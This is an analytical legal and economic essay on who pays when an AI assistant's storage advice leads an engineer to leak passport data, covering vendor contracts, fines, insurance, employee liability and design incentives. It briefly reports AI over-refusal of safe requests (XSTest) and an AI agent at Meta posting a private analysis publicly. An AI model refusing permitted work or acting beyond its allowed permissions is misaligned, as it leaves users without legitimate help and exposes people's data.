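OpenAI's exception for gross negligence is valuable but hard to use. Ireland's Supreme Court applied a similar exception in a 2012 dispute over the European Computer Driving Licence, and lifted a cap on liability. The courts in that case took gross negligence to mean falling short of the required standard of care by a significant margin. One bad answer would not meet that test, but releasing an assistant known to recommend public folders might.

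California law governs Anthropic's terms for customers outside Europe. Under Section 1668 of the state's Civil Code, a party cannot contract out of responsibility for its own fraud or wilful injury, but it can usually cap its liability for ordinary negligence.

Under Article 13 of the EU's Data Act, an unfair term that one company imposes on another does not bind the second company if the contract was made after 12 September 2025. A term that limits liability for gross negligence is always unfair. The rule covers only terms about data access, data use, and liability for breaking data-related obligations, so it could help if the vendor mishandled the pasted passport page, but it probably does not cover bad advice. The customer must also have tried to negotiate the term, so the travel company should keep the email in which it asked for a higher cap.

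#### Passing on a GDPR fine

No contract can make the regulator fine the vendor instead of the travel company, and it is doubtful whether the company could recover the fine from the vendor afterwards. The fine punishes the company for its own negligence, and a court may decide that it would lose its purpose if someone else paid. Germany's BGH raised a similar question in competition law in 2025, when it asked the CJEU whether a company may recover a cartel fine from the manager responsible.

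The point matters little under a standard cap, because the likely fine of €800,000 to €1.6 million would count towards the same €60,000 limit as the compensation. It matters much more to a company that has negotiated a high cap or an indemnity for data breaches. The contract should then specify whether regulatory fines are included.

#### People outside the contract

The passport holders never agreed to these terms, so the terms cannot limit their claims. If they prove in court that the vendor was careless, the vendor must pay the full award, even if that is many times the annual fee. The vendor can still use the contract as evidence, for example to argue that it reasonably expected the travel company to check the advice because the company had agreed to do so.

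### The dispute over caps

A vendor that charges the travel company €60,000 a year would need 50 years of those fees to cover a €3 million loss. With 1,000 similar customers, it would collect €60 million a year, which 20 such losses would use up. The losses could also happen at the same time, because one flaw in a model can affect every customer in the same week.

Vendors can add that they do not know what a customer keeps in its storage or whether it has blocked public folders. The customer knows both and can easily prevent the loss. A customer that could recover everything might also be less careful with its own safeguards. Without a cap, vendors would have to charge careful customers more to cover the losses of careless ones. The caps in these contracts also protect customers, since they generally limit both sides' liability.

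Customers can fairly reply that the vendor is far more likely than any one of them to know that the assistant gives dangerous storage advice, because the vendor sees its own test results and complaints from thousands of users. A small customer also has little power to negotiate, and it gains nothing from changing vendors if they all use the same liability cap. The duty to check every answer is hard to reconcile with the reason for buying an assistant, which is to save skilled people's time.

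The copyright indemnities are customers' strongest evidence that vendors could offer more. Google Cloud said its indemnity was meant to reassure customers about using generative AI. Vendors accepted a potentially large liability because customers were reluctant to buy without that protection. However, copyright claims may be easier for a vendor to manage than data-protection claims, because the vendor chooses the training data but not the customer's storage settings.

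The vendors' arguments justify a cap, but not one set at one year's fees. That amount depends on the assistant's price, not on how much harm its advice can do. A fairer contract might keep the ordinary cap for most mistakes and set a higher one for dangerous advice that the vendor knew about and failed to correct or disclose.

### Insurance the company may already have

Cyber insurance typically pays for investigating a breach, notifying and compensating the people affected, and defending claims. Many policies cover careless disclosure by an employee as well as outside attacks. If the travel company's policy had a €5 million limit and a €50,000 deductible, the insurer could pay €2.95 million of the €3 million. The insurer would normally take over the company's claim against the vendor, subject to the same cap.

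The policy may not cover the fine. A 2018 guide by DLA Piper and the insurance broker Aon found that GDPR fines were insurable in only two of 30 European countries, Finland and Norway.

The missing safeguards could put the rest of the claim at risk. In 2015 the insurer Columbia Casualty sued Cottage Health, a California hospital group, after paying towards a $4.125 million settlement over patient records left accessible on the internet. The insurer argued that the hospitals had not maintained the security described in their application. The court dismissed the lawsuit because the insurer had not tried mediation first, so it did not rule on this argument. In 2022 another insurer, Travelers, sued to cancel a cyber policy because the customer had allegedly misstated its use of multi-factor authentication, a login check with more than one step. The customer agreed to the cancellation. If the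 travel company had told its insurer that it encrypted passport numbers, it could face the same argument.

Professional indemnity insurance, known in the US as errors and omissions cover, pays for claims that someone did professional work carelessly. It may matter more to the vendor than to the travel company. If passport holders won a negligence claim against a small vendor, its policy could be the main source of their compensation.

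#### AI exclusions

A policy that does not mention AI would often treat the engineer's mistake like any other human error. Insurers have started to worry that they haven't priced this risk. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators to let them offer policies with AI exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans to use them at the time.

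Berkley's exclusion removes cover for claims arising from any use of AI by anyone. It applies to certain liability policies, including professional ones, and also mentions inadequate AI policies and training. An engineer who follows an assistant's advice is using AI, so the exclusion would probably apply even though a human made the decision.

Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. They apply to general liability insurance, which covers risks such as injuries to visitors. The wording excludes harm "arising out of" generative AI, and many US courts read that phrase as requiring only a loose causal connection. The exclusions may make little difference to the passport leak, because many general liability policies already exclude data breaches.

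To reduce its fine or recover money from the vendor, the company will emphasise that its engineer followed the assistant's advice. If the company's insurance policy has an AI exclusion, the insurer can cite the same fact to refuse payment. The company cannot honestly give the insurer a different account, so it needs to get the exclusion removed or narrowed before it buys the policy.

#### New cover for AI mistakes

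Some insurers now cover AI risks expressly, but their policies do not always fit advice that a person follows.

| Cover | What it insures | If an engineer follows bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition's addition to its cyber policies (2024) | Security failures caused by AI | Uncertain, because the engineer changed the setting, though ordinary cover for human error may apply |
| Armilla's policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London (2025) | Claims caused by an AI tool that performs worse than expected | Depends on the assistant's expected error rate |

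Armilla assesses an AI system before insuring it. According to the Financial Times, the policy pays only if the system performs below the initial expectations, so a mistake alone is not enough. This seriously limits the policy's value to the travel company. If the assistant gave unsafe storage advice in 10% of the assessment's tests and was still doing so at that rate when the leak happened, the policy might pay nothing, because the engineer's bad answer would fall within the expected error rate. The travel company would do better with a cyber policy that expressly covers employees' mistakes "whether or not they relied on AI".

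## Decide whether the employee can be made to answer

Since the travel company can recover so little from its vendor, it may try to recover some of the money from its own engineer. Regulators and prosecutors are unlikely to pursue an engineer who followed the advice in good faith. The engineer is more likely to face discipline, up to dismissal. In Germany the company could also claim part of its loss from the engineer, but only if the engineer was more than slightly careless.

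### Fines and prosecution

A data-protection authority cannot normally fine the engineer, who is neither a controller nor a processor. In Datenschutzkonferenz's *Unternehmen haften für Datenschutzverstöße ihrer Beschäftigten!* (2019), Germany's regulators resolved that companies are liable for their staff's infringements except for "excesses", acts that no one could reasonably consider part of the company's business. Repairing a report is not an excess. Personal fines are for private misuse. Heuking's *Higher Regional Court of Stuttgart* (2025) describes a police officer who was fined €1,500 for looking up a colleague.

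If the engineer worked in the UK, section 170 of the *Data Protection Act 2018* would make it an offence to obtain or disclose personal data "knowingly or recklessly" without the controller's consent. A reckless person sees a risk and unreasonably takes it, so carelessness is not enough. An engineer who thought that "everyone" meant everyone in the company did not see the risk of publishing anything. One who understood the advice and knew about the passports is much closer to committing the offence. People have a defence if they reasonably believed that the controller would have agreed had it known the circumstances. No travel company would agree to publish passport numbers, but the defence might help an engineer who had good reason to think the folder held only harmless figures.

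In practice, prosecutors pursue people who snoop on personal data or sell it. The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for England and Wales, *Data Protection Act 2018*, describes typical cases as unjustified access to health or financial records, and states that the Act allows only fines. Local Government Lawyer reports that the Information Commissioner's Office investigated 92 cases involving section 170 of the Act in the five years to June 2023. One car-rental employee who had accessed customers' records received a £265 fine.

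A prison sentence requires another statute. ICO's *Herefordshire employee handed suspended sentence for illegally accessing personal information* (2026) describes a council employee who read sensitive records about relatives and families he knew. He received a two-month suspended sentence under the Computer Misuse Act, which punishes unauthorised access. The engineer had permission to change the folder's settings, so that offence does not apply. Germany's data-protection offences require a commercial purpose, payment, or an intention to enrich someone or cause harm, none of which the engineer had.

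### The German scale of employee liability

Under ordinary German contract law, a person who carelessly causes a loss owes all of it. The labour courts make an exception for employees because, as MTH Partner's *Labour law* explains, even the most careful employee makes mistakes, and the employer chooses the equipment and the working environment. The exception once covered only hazardous work. According to DGUV's *Haftung des Arbeitnehmers*, the Federal Labour Court extended it in 1994 to all work prompted by the business and done under the employment relationship.

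Arbeitskammer des Saarlandes' *Haftungsrechtliche Fragen*, a guide from a German chamber of employees, supplies the examples for slight and ordinary negligence below.

| Degree of fault | What the employee owes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Slight negligence | Nothing | Papers vanish because nobody locked them away during a fire alarm |
| Ordinary negligence | A share, usually no more than half | A worker enters the wrong measurements for cutting a part |
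| Gross negligence | Normally everything, but courts can reduce it | A cleaner presses the wrong button on a medical scanner |
| Intent | Everything | A worker destroys records out of spite |

A court can greatly reduce the sum an employee owes. Juraexamen.info, a site for law students, explains the system with the cleaner's case from 2010. She earned €320 a month at a medical practice. One Sunday she tried to silence an alarm on a scanner and shut down its magnet instead, and the repair cost about €30,000. The Federal Labour Court found gross negligence but held her liable for only €3,840, a year's pay.

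For ordinary negligence, courts set the employee's share of the loss based on factors such as the employee's pay, the risk of the work and whether the employer could have insured against the loss. The employer must prove the employee's fault, according to Universität Potsdam's *Fall innerbetrieblicher Schadensausgleich*. Poor organisation by the employer can also count against its claim, under a 2007 judgment reproduced by the legal publisher Haufe. This would seriously weaken the travel company's claim.

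The company cannot avoid the scale by adding a clause to its AI policy that makes staff liable for whatever they copy from an assistant, because German courts do not let contracts worsen the employee's position. The public-sector collective agreement that Haufe quotes protects municipal staff further, making them liable only if they acted with intent or gross negligence.

### The engineer in four variants

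Suppose the company has paid €150,000 in compensation and the engineer earns €5,000 a month.

| Facts | Likely degree of fault | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Approved assistant, no warning | Slight, or the low end of ordinary | The engineer's knowledge of cloud permissions |
| Specific warning ignored | Gross, if the engineer knew about the passports | Whether the engineer understood the warning |
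| Required review skipped | Ordinary | Whether managers tolerated skipping it |
| Private account used despite a ban | Ordinary | Whether the ban had anything to do with the leak |

When the company supplied the assistant and the answer contained no warning, the engineer did roughly what the employer expected. A cloud specialist should still have recognised that the folder was public. Someone who only looks after reports has a better excuse, and automation bias makes the lapse easier to understand.

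If the answer had said that anyone on the internet could read the folder, and the engineer opened it knowing what was inside, a court could reasonably find gross negligence.

Skipping a review to get a report running again looks like ordinary negligence, though it could be gross negligence if the engineer knew that the review existed to catch public folders. The company would also have to show that the reviewer would probably have stopped the change. If team leaders routinely approved changes after they had been made, much of the fault is theirs.

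In the private-account variant, the engineer deliberately broke the ban, but that alone does not make them fully liable. The 2007 judgment requires the employee's fault to extend to the damage as well as to the breach of duty, and the engineer did not mean to leak passports. If the approved assistant would have given the same answer, breaking the ban made no difference to the leak.

A company would also have a weaker complaint if it had banned private accounts without offering an alternative. Datenschutzkonferenz's *KI und Datenschutz* advises employers to protect staff by setting up work accounts for AI tools. Högemann, Hauff and Thomas (2026) recommend limiting unapproved AI use through licensed or in-house tools, training, monitoring and clear permissions. Without a ban, using a tool like ChatGPT does not usually break the employee's duty to do the work in person. Hogan Lovells' *Arbeitsrechtliche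 Aspekte beim Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz* reasons that a person mostly still has to revise the output. This reasoning is less convincing for an engineer who applies an answer unchanged.

Half of €150,000 would be €75,000, or 15 months' pay. A court would probably order much less because of the missing safeguards. An illustrative 10% share would be €15,000. The company may decide not to sue even for that, since a trial would put its own security failures on record.

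#### If the passport holders sue the engineer

On the majority view described in Brandi's *Informationen zum Datenschutz* (2025), the passport holders could claim from the engineer under the GDPR only if the engineer had acted outside their work duties, which is known as an "excess".

The passport holders could try a German tort claim against the engineer, although courts rarely award much for distress. The scale that divides liability between employer and employee does not bind outsiders, so the engineer could owe them the full amount. The engineer could then require the employer, the travel company, to pay its share. That right is worth nothing if the company is insolvent, which is also when the passport holders would have most reason to sue an individual.

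### Morrisons and employer liability in the UK

UK courts hold employers liable for wrongs that staff commit in the course of their employment, a rule called vicarious liability. The leading data case is the UK Supreme Court's *WM Morrison Supermarkets plc (Appellant) v Various Claimants (Respondent)* (2020). Andrew Skelton, a Morrisons employee with a grudge against the company, copied payroll data it had entrusted to him, put it on a file-sharing site and later sent it to newspapers. A court sentenced him to eight years in prison, and more than 5,500 of his colleagues sued Morrisons.

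The claimants won in the lower courts but lost in the Supreme Court. According to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment*, the justices held that publishing the data online was not part of Skelton's "field of activities", because Morrisons had never authorised him to do it. The fact that his job gave him the opportunity was not enough to make Morrisons liable. His motive also mattered, because he was trying to harm his employer's business rather than further it.

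The engineer's position is almost the opposite, because changing storage settings was part of the job and the purpose was to get the company's report running. A UK court would very probably hold the company liable, even if the method broke a company rule. New Law Journal (2020) took the same view the day after the ruling, concluding that an employer is likely to escape liability only if the employee was vindictive. The Supreme Court also rejected Morrisons' argument that data-protection legislation excludes vicarious liability.

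The Morrisons decision does not give a company a defence for its own poor security. The trial judge largely cleared Morrisons of direct fault, and the claimants later lost on vicarious liability. A judge would be unlikely to clear the travel company of direct fault.

UK law lets an employer recover more from the employee than German law does. In Lister v Romford Ice (1957), the House of Lords held a lorry driver liable to his employer after he carelessly ran over his father, a fellow employee. The employer's insurer had brought the claim. Insurers later agreed among themselves not to bring such claims unless the employee had colluded or acted wilfully, so the rule is still law but is rarely used. An employer also cannot deduct the money from wages without a statutory or contractual right, or the worker's prior written agreement.

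### Employer liability and recovery in the US

In the US, an employee remains liable for carelessness at work even when the employer is liable too, so a passport holder could sue the engineer. Few would do so, because the company has far more money.

In principle, an employer that has paid for a breach can recover the money from the careless employee. California largely reverses this. Section 2802 of its Labor Code requires employers to cover the losses that employees necessarily incur in doing their jobs, which can include the cost of a lawsuit by an outsider. Another section still makes an employee liable to the employer for a "culpable degree of negligence", but the state's wage rules forbid employers to deduct losses such as breakages from wages unless the employee was dishonest, wilful or grossly negligent. For an engineer who followed plausible advice, the result is close to Germany's,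 except that California does not split the loss between employer and employee in cases of ordinary negligence.

### Dismissal

Discipline is the most practical sanction because the employer doesn't have to prove financial loss. It also depends more on whether the engineer broke rules than on the harm that resulted. The engineer with the private account might therefore owe the company little but still be the easiest of the four to dismiss.

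German courts weigh both sides' interests in each dismissal case. In Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Fristlose Kündigung* (2010), known as the Emmely case, the Federal Labour Court held that even a crime against the employer does not automatically justify dismissal. A cashier with some 30 years' service had cashed in bottle-deposit vouchers worth €1.30 that did not belong to her, and she kept her job. If a warning was enough in her case, it should also be enough for an employee who makes a first honest mistake with an approved assistant.

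UK tribunals ask whether dismissal was within the range of reasonable responses, so they would consider the engineer's training and the company's instructions. Most US employees have no comparable protection. Their employers can dismiss them for almost any reason that is not discriminatory or retaliatory, including a mistake that any colleague might have made.

### Colleagues, managers and security officers

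The person who made the change is rarely the only employee involved. The Verge reports that an engineer at Meta asked an agent for an analysis that only the engineer was supposed to see. Asking for it was not careless in itself, and the engineer did not choose to publish the answer. The case against the engineer would be stronger if they had given the agent permission to post, or had seen the wrong answer on the forum and left it there.

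A manager who told staff to use the assistant made a more important decision than the employee who used it. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* cites unnamed sources who said that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI at least once a week. The same sources blamed AI tools for outages and said that the tools had the same permissions as workers, but that their output did not go through the usual approval. Amazon replied that there was only one incident, a brief one in December 2025, and attributed it to "user error" in access controls, not to AI. It then introduced mandatory peer review for access to its live systems. If the missing review was worth adding afterwards, whoever decided to go without it shares responsibility with the user.

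At the travel company, a manager who set a usage target and provided no training could be more at fault than the engineer. As an employee, the manager would have the same protection under the German scale. Managing directors generally lack this protection, and a company can sue them for careless management. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission's 2023 order against the alcohol-delivery company Drizly also bound its chief executive personally, requiring him to set up a security programme at certain companies he later runs.

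A security officer who asked in writing for a block on public folders but did not get the budget has a good defence to any claim, and a much better one than an officer who never asked. In the best-known US prosecution of a security officer, though, a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, in 2022 for hiding a data breach from federal investigators. He received probation.

### The moral crumple zone

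*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) named the worry that the nearest human, who has limited control, takes the blame for a system's failure. That person protects the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame, just as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and early headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and managers had ignored a recurring fault in the filters. Another example is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later found that the software had misidentified the pedestrian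 and that Uber had disabled the car's own automatic braking. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors never charged Uber.

Meta's statement that its engineer could have "known better, or did other checks" fits the pattern. So does Amazon's phrase "user error".

The crumple zone idea fits the law of data breaches less well. Elish was writing about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and noted that some failures produce no crumple zone. When a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, people blamed its software and manufacturer because the technicians could not have known anything was wrong. European law also shields the engineer from responsibility. The GDPR makes the company responsible, GP v juris stops it from escaping liability by blaming its staff, and the German scale limits what it can claim back from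 them. The engineer is most exposed to consequences such as press statements, performance reviews and, in the US, dismissal, which the law regulates least.

The engineer also had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island. Anyone able to open the folder could have looked up what the new setting meant. It is fair to expect the engineer to have checked this, but not to blame them for the missing block and encryption, which were other people's decisions.

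#### Whether a personal duty keeps people checking

The main reply to Elish is that people who answer for their decisions check more carefully. Some evidence supports this. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) had students do simulated flight tasks with an unreliable automated aid. Those who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. In an earlier study of professional pilots by the same group, outside pressure to justify decisions did not have this effect, but pilots who already felt responsible did check more.

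These experiments support asking an engineer to explain a change before making it. They do not show that the threat of dismissal or a damages claim would improve checking, because no participant faced either. A personal duty to check works only if the person has the time, knowledge and authority to do the check.

#### Whether punishment hides mistakes

Punishment can also discourage people from reporting what went wrong. Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, compared eight hospital nursing units and expected the better-led ones to make fewer medication errors. Those units recorded more, apparently because their nurses were less afraid to report them, though eight units are too few to be sure.

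In 2001 Denmark made reporting in air traffic control confidential and protected staff from punishment for what they reported. Reports rose from 15 to 980 in a year. Protection from punishment may not explain all of the increase, because the same law also made reporting compulsory and penalised staff who failed to report. Staff could still be punished for gross negligence. EU aviation law now makes a similar distinction between honest mistakes and serious disregard of an obvious risk.

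Privacy regulators have a similar interest in candid reports. The Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution to Address the Role of Human Error in Personal Data Breaches* (2019) describes statistics on breaches and their causes as essential for deciding how to prevent them. An employee who fears dismissal may leave the assistant's advice out of the report, particularly if it came from a private account.

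An employee's silence could harm the travel company more than the original mistake. An engineer who noticed the public folder and reported it at once might have prevented the download. If the download had already happened and the engineer quietly closed the folder, the company would not know there were people to warn. A sensible staff policy would therefore promise not to dismiss anyone for an honest mistake they report promptly, and reserve serious discipline for concealment and for knowingly taking an obvious risk.

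## Compare what each allocation does to assistant design

Liability rules affect how safe AI assistants become, because companies have most reason to prevent the losses they expect to pay for. The table shows who pays first and who bears the final cost in the invented case when the assistant only gives advice.

| Regime | Who pays first | Who bears the cost in the end |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR fine | Travel company | Travel company |
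| GDPR compensation | Travel company | Travel company or its insurer, less up to €60,000 from the vendor |
| AI Act fine | Whichever company broke its own duty | The same company |
| EU product liability (deleted private photographs, not leaked passports) | Vendor | Vendor, perhaps with a contribution from the travel company |
| German fault-based claim against the vendor | Vendor, if claimants prove carelessness | Vendor, perhaps with a contribution from the travel company |
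| California privacy law | Travel company | Travel company or its insurer |
| US tort law | Either company, if careless | Both, according to fault, unless their contract shifts the cost |
| Harm that nobody claims for | Passport holders | Passport holders |

The engineer is not in the table because the loss usually stays with the employer, although a German court could make a careless engineer contribute. For the passport leak, the travel company nearly always pays first and can rarely recover more than a year's fees from the vendor. The vendor, which designs the assistant, therefore has little financial reason to prevent such leaks.

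### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

A well-known economic test assigns liability to whoever could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. It comes from Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar who wanted accident law to minimise the total cost of accidents, including the costs of prevention and of running the courts. Pardolesi and Tassone explain in *Guido Calabresi on Torts* that he wanted to replace fault with strict liability for the "cheapest cost avoider". Under the test Hirschoff and Calabresi propose in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972), a court would decide which party was "in the best position to make the cost-benefit analysis" and act on it, without having to decide whether that party should have prevented the accident.

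Pardolesi and Tassone describe a case in which a pupil fell against the glass wall of a school gym and was severely injured. In 2003 a court in Venice held the education ministry liable, partly because the school could control the risk and pay for precautions, while the pupil could have avoided the risk only by skipping the class.

The passport holders are in the same position as the pupil, so the choice is between the two companies. The vendor can correct the advice for all its customers at once, while the travel company can block public access to its own folders.

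Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2005) points out that the idea of a single cheapest avoider assumes that either party could prevent the accident alone. When both can reduce the risk, each should take the precautions that are worth their cost. In Shavell's model, a negligence rule can achieve this if the court knows what those precautions are. If the victim could not have prevented the harm, a court applying strict liability needs only to measure it. Strict liability also gives companies a reason to take precautions that a court cannot observe, such as selecting training examples carefully.

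Shavell also shows when a vendor would make its product safe without any liability. If customers can see how risky each product is, they add the expected loss to the price and buy the product with the lowest total. If they know only the average risk, a vendor cannot charge more for a safer product, so it has no reason to spend money on safety. Buyers of AI assistants are closer to the second situation, because few can measure how often a particular assistant gives dangerous storage advice.

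### A worked example

Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that the assistant's advice causes a leak. If all 30,000 affected people in Germany won €100 each, the travel company would owe €3 million, so the expected loss is €60,000 a year.

The travel company could have a second engineer review the changes the assistant recommends, which would cost €20,000 a year and halve the risk. The vendor could redesign the assistant to recommend narrower access, which would cost €1,000 a year per customer and cut the risk to 0.8%. These costs and risks are illustrative.

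| Precaution | Yearly cost | Yearly risk | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | 2% | €60,000 | €60,000 |
| Deployer's review | €20,000 | 1% | €30,000 | €50,000 |
| Vendor's redesign | €1,000 | 0.8% | €24,000 | €25,000 |
| Both | €21,000 | 0.4% | €12,000 | €33,000 |

The redesign alone is the cheapest option. Adding the review would cost another €20,000 and prevent only €12,000 of expected loss.

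If the vendor must pay for leaks, but only up to its €60,000 liability cap, it expects to pay 2% of €60,000, or €1,200 a year, without the redesign and €480 with it. It would be spending €1,000 to save €720. The redesign would save the vendor money only if the cap exceeded about €83,000, or about €167,000 if the travel company's review had already halved the risk.

Yet a customer that bore the whole loss and had no review would gain €36,000 a year from the redesign. The customer should be willing to pay the vendor far more than €1,000 for the redesign, but only if it could see that the redesigned assistant was safer.

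#### When few people claim

Suppose people claim for only a tenth of the harm, so that each leak leads to claims of €300,000. The real expected loss is still €60,000 a year, but the two companies together expect to pay only €6,000. The review would now save the travel company at most €3,000, so it would not be worth €20,000. The redesign would save a fully liable vendor €3,600, so it would still be worth €1,000. With the cap, the vendor would again save only €720.

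The next table shows which precaution each rule would produce and the total yearly cost, including the harm that nobody claims for.

| Who pays the claims | All harm claimed | A tenth claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer alone | Review, €50,000 | Neither, €60,000 |
| Vendor up to €60,000, deployer the rest | Review, €50,000 | Neither, €60,000 |
| Vendor 30%, deployer 70%, no cap | Redesign, €25,000 | Redesign, €25,000 |
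| Vendor alone, no cap | Redesign, €25,000 | Redesign, €25,000 |

When people don't claim for all of the harm, Shavell's remedy is to raise the damages in proportion. If they claim for only a tenth of it, each successful claimant would receive ten times their loss. The GDPR does not allow this, because compensation may only cover the damage. A fine can make up part of the shortfall. If the travel company expected a €1.6 million fine on top of €300,000 in claims, the review would save it €19,000 a year, almost as much as the review costs. But a fine on the travel company gives the vendor no reason to redesign the assistant.

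#### How far to trust the example

The result depends heavily on which precautions the example compares. A general block on public folders would be much better than a second reviewer. If the block cost €500 a year and cut the risk to 0.1%, the total cost would be only €3,500, and the travel company would be the cheapest avoider by far. The case for making the vendor pay is therefore stronger for mistakes that no simple setting can stop. Even with the block in place, the €1,000 redesign would save another €1,800 if it cut the remaining risk by the same 60%.

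Whether the redesign pays also depends on how many customers the vendor has. If it had a fixed cost of €1 million a year, a vendor with 1,000 customers would spend €1,000 per customer. Once the vendor had about 1,400 customers, the redesign would pay even under the €60,000 cap. Large vendors may therefore need less legal pressure than small ones to adopt it.

A vendor with more liability would also charge more. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a theoretical study of an AI provider and the companies that build on its model, describes a case in which provider liability raises fees but leaves safety investment unchanged. In the worked example, the vendor would still redesign the assistant, because that would reduce its own costs. It might then raise its yearly fee from €60,000 to about €85,000, but the travel company would gain because it would no longer face €50,000 a year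 in losses and review costs.

### Which design features the rules reward

**Asking what data a folder holds.** Clarifying questions can improve an assistant's answers. In *ClarifyGPT* (2023), Mu, Shi and colleagues had GPT-4 ask about unclear programming tasks before writing code, and its success rate on one benchmark rose from 71% to 81%. The benchmark measured whether the code worked, not whether it was secure, so the result is only indirect evidence that asking about data would make an assistant's advice more secure.

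US negligence law gives vendors some reason to add such a question, because claimants can point to it as an easy precaution. But the question can also hurt the vendor. If the engineer answers "passports" and the assistant still recommends opening the folder, the vendor can no longer argue that the assistant had no information about how sensitive the files were. Strict liability avoids this problem, because the vendor would owe the same amount whether or not the assistant had asked.

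Proposing the narrowest access would have solved the engineer's problem without relying on anyone to notice a danger. Judging by Firouzi and colleagues' tests, a standing instruction from the vendor to give secure answers would help, but it would leave many bad answers.

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, explain why limits on an AI agent help even when it keeps making mistakes. They estimate the expected harm by multiplying the agent's chance of failure by the value at risk, the agent's authority and how far the failure spreads, so halving its authority would halve the expected harm. They have not tested this conceptual formula, but the same logic applies to the access an assistant recommends.

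EU product-liability law creates the most direct incentive to include this feature, because a claimant can argue that the assistant was unsafe if it ignored an equally effective and safer step. That incentive does not apply to the passport leak.

**Warning before public exposure.** A specific warning at the moment of danger can work well, but its effect depends heavily on its type and design. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt examined more than 25 million browser warnings. They found that Firefox users ignored about a tenth of malware and phishing warnings, while Chrome users ignored 70% of warnings about insecure connections.

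Under negligence law, a clear warning helps a vendor show that it took care. A warning can also shift the loss to the deployer or even the engineer, so a vendor may add one instead of correcting the advice. This tactic is less effective under EU product-liability law, where a warning does not excuse an otherwise defective product.

Before the engineer changes anything, the assistant could do a test run that shows who would be able to read the folder afterwards. The test has to check access, not just whether the reporting job runs. Automatic scanners can already detect many access errors, but it is unclear how many leaks an assistant's test runs would prevent.

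The GDPR's security duty gives the travel company a reason to buy an assistant with this feature, but it may also discourage the vendor from offering it. To check the folder, the assistant might have to read personal data on the vendor's servers, which would make the vendor a processor, subject to legal duties and possible fines. An assistant that doesn't check the folder gives worse advice but exposes its vendor to less legal risk. A check that reads only the access settings, or runs on the customer's own servers, would largely avoid this problem.

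Keeping records can help a vendor find and correct the advice that caused a leak, though it does not prevent the first leak. *Operational Agency* (2026), a proposal for tracing responsibility in AI systems, argues that courts should treat documented safety work as evidence that a product was not defective. That would reward vendors for testing their assistants and keeping the results.

Present law gives vendors mixed incentives. EU product-liability law penalises a vendor that withholds evidence from a court, but under a fault-based rule the vendor's own test results may be the claimant's best evidence. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of AI insurance, reports that companies sometimes bury the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence.

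**Declining.** An assistant that refuses to answer cannot give bad advice, but it often refuses harmless requests too. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues found in *XSTest* (2023) that a version of Meta's Llama 2 fully refused more than a third of 250 safe questions, many of which only sounded dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer program. That model is old, but the trade-off remains. An engineer who gets no answer will look elsewhere, perhaps on a forum with equally poor advice. The assistant would do better to decline only the public setting and offer the narrow one.

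#### Rules that reward disclaimers or refusal

Contracts give vendors the clearest reason to rely on disclaimers. A term that makes the customer responsible for checking every answer takes little effort to write and protects the vendor however poor the advice is. Vendors can also meet the AI Act's labelling rules without improving the assistant's answers, by telling users that they are dealing with AI. US law on deceptive practices encourages vendors to advertise modestly, which is useful but does not make the assistant safer either.

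Uncapped strict liability makes excessive refusal more likely. Suppose storage questions account for 2% of the vendor's yearly fee, or €1,200. After the redesign, a fully liable vendor would still expect to pay €24,000 a year for leaks. Unless it could raise its price, it would be better off refusing all storage questions, even though customers may value the answers at far more than €1,200.

A negligence rule creates less pressure to refuse, because a vendor that takes reasonable care owes nothing for the accidents that still happen. But *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) compares the two rules with attention to how much of a risky activity people undertake, as well as how carefully they do it. Under negligence, a careful vendor can ignore the remaining harm when it decides which questions its assistant should answer, so it may offer advice in areas where even a careful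 assistant does more harm than good.

### Evidence that liability changes conduct

There is little direct evidence on how liability affects the design of AI assistants. Studies of data-breach laws and medical devices offer the most useful comparisons.

#### Breach-notification laws

Breach-notification laws could reduce identity theft in two ways. Companies might improve their security to avoid bad publicity, and people who receive a notice can protect themselves, for example by freezing their credit.

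*Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 to compare changes in identity theft between states that had adopted disclosure laws and states that had not. The laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1%.

Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, found that the effect of these laws on reported identity theft depends on their details. For each state that adopted a provision, Kesari compared identity theft reports over about 20 years with those from a weighted mix of other states.

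| Provision | Change in identity-theft reports |
|---|---|
| Companies must notify a state regulator | About 10% fewer |
| Notification duty also covers encrypted data | About 10% fewer |
| Companies must notify the people affected | About 3–5% fewer |
| People can sue | About 3–5% fewer |
| Companies must report even low-risk breaches | About 5% more |

These results suggest that a regulator's attention can have more effect than the threat of a lawsuit. They do not show that companies improved their security, because people may have protected themselves better instead.

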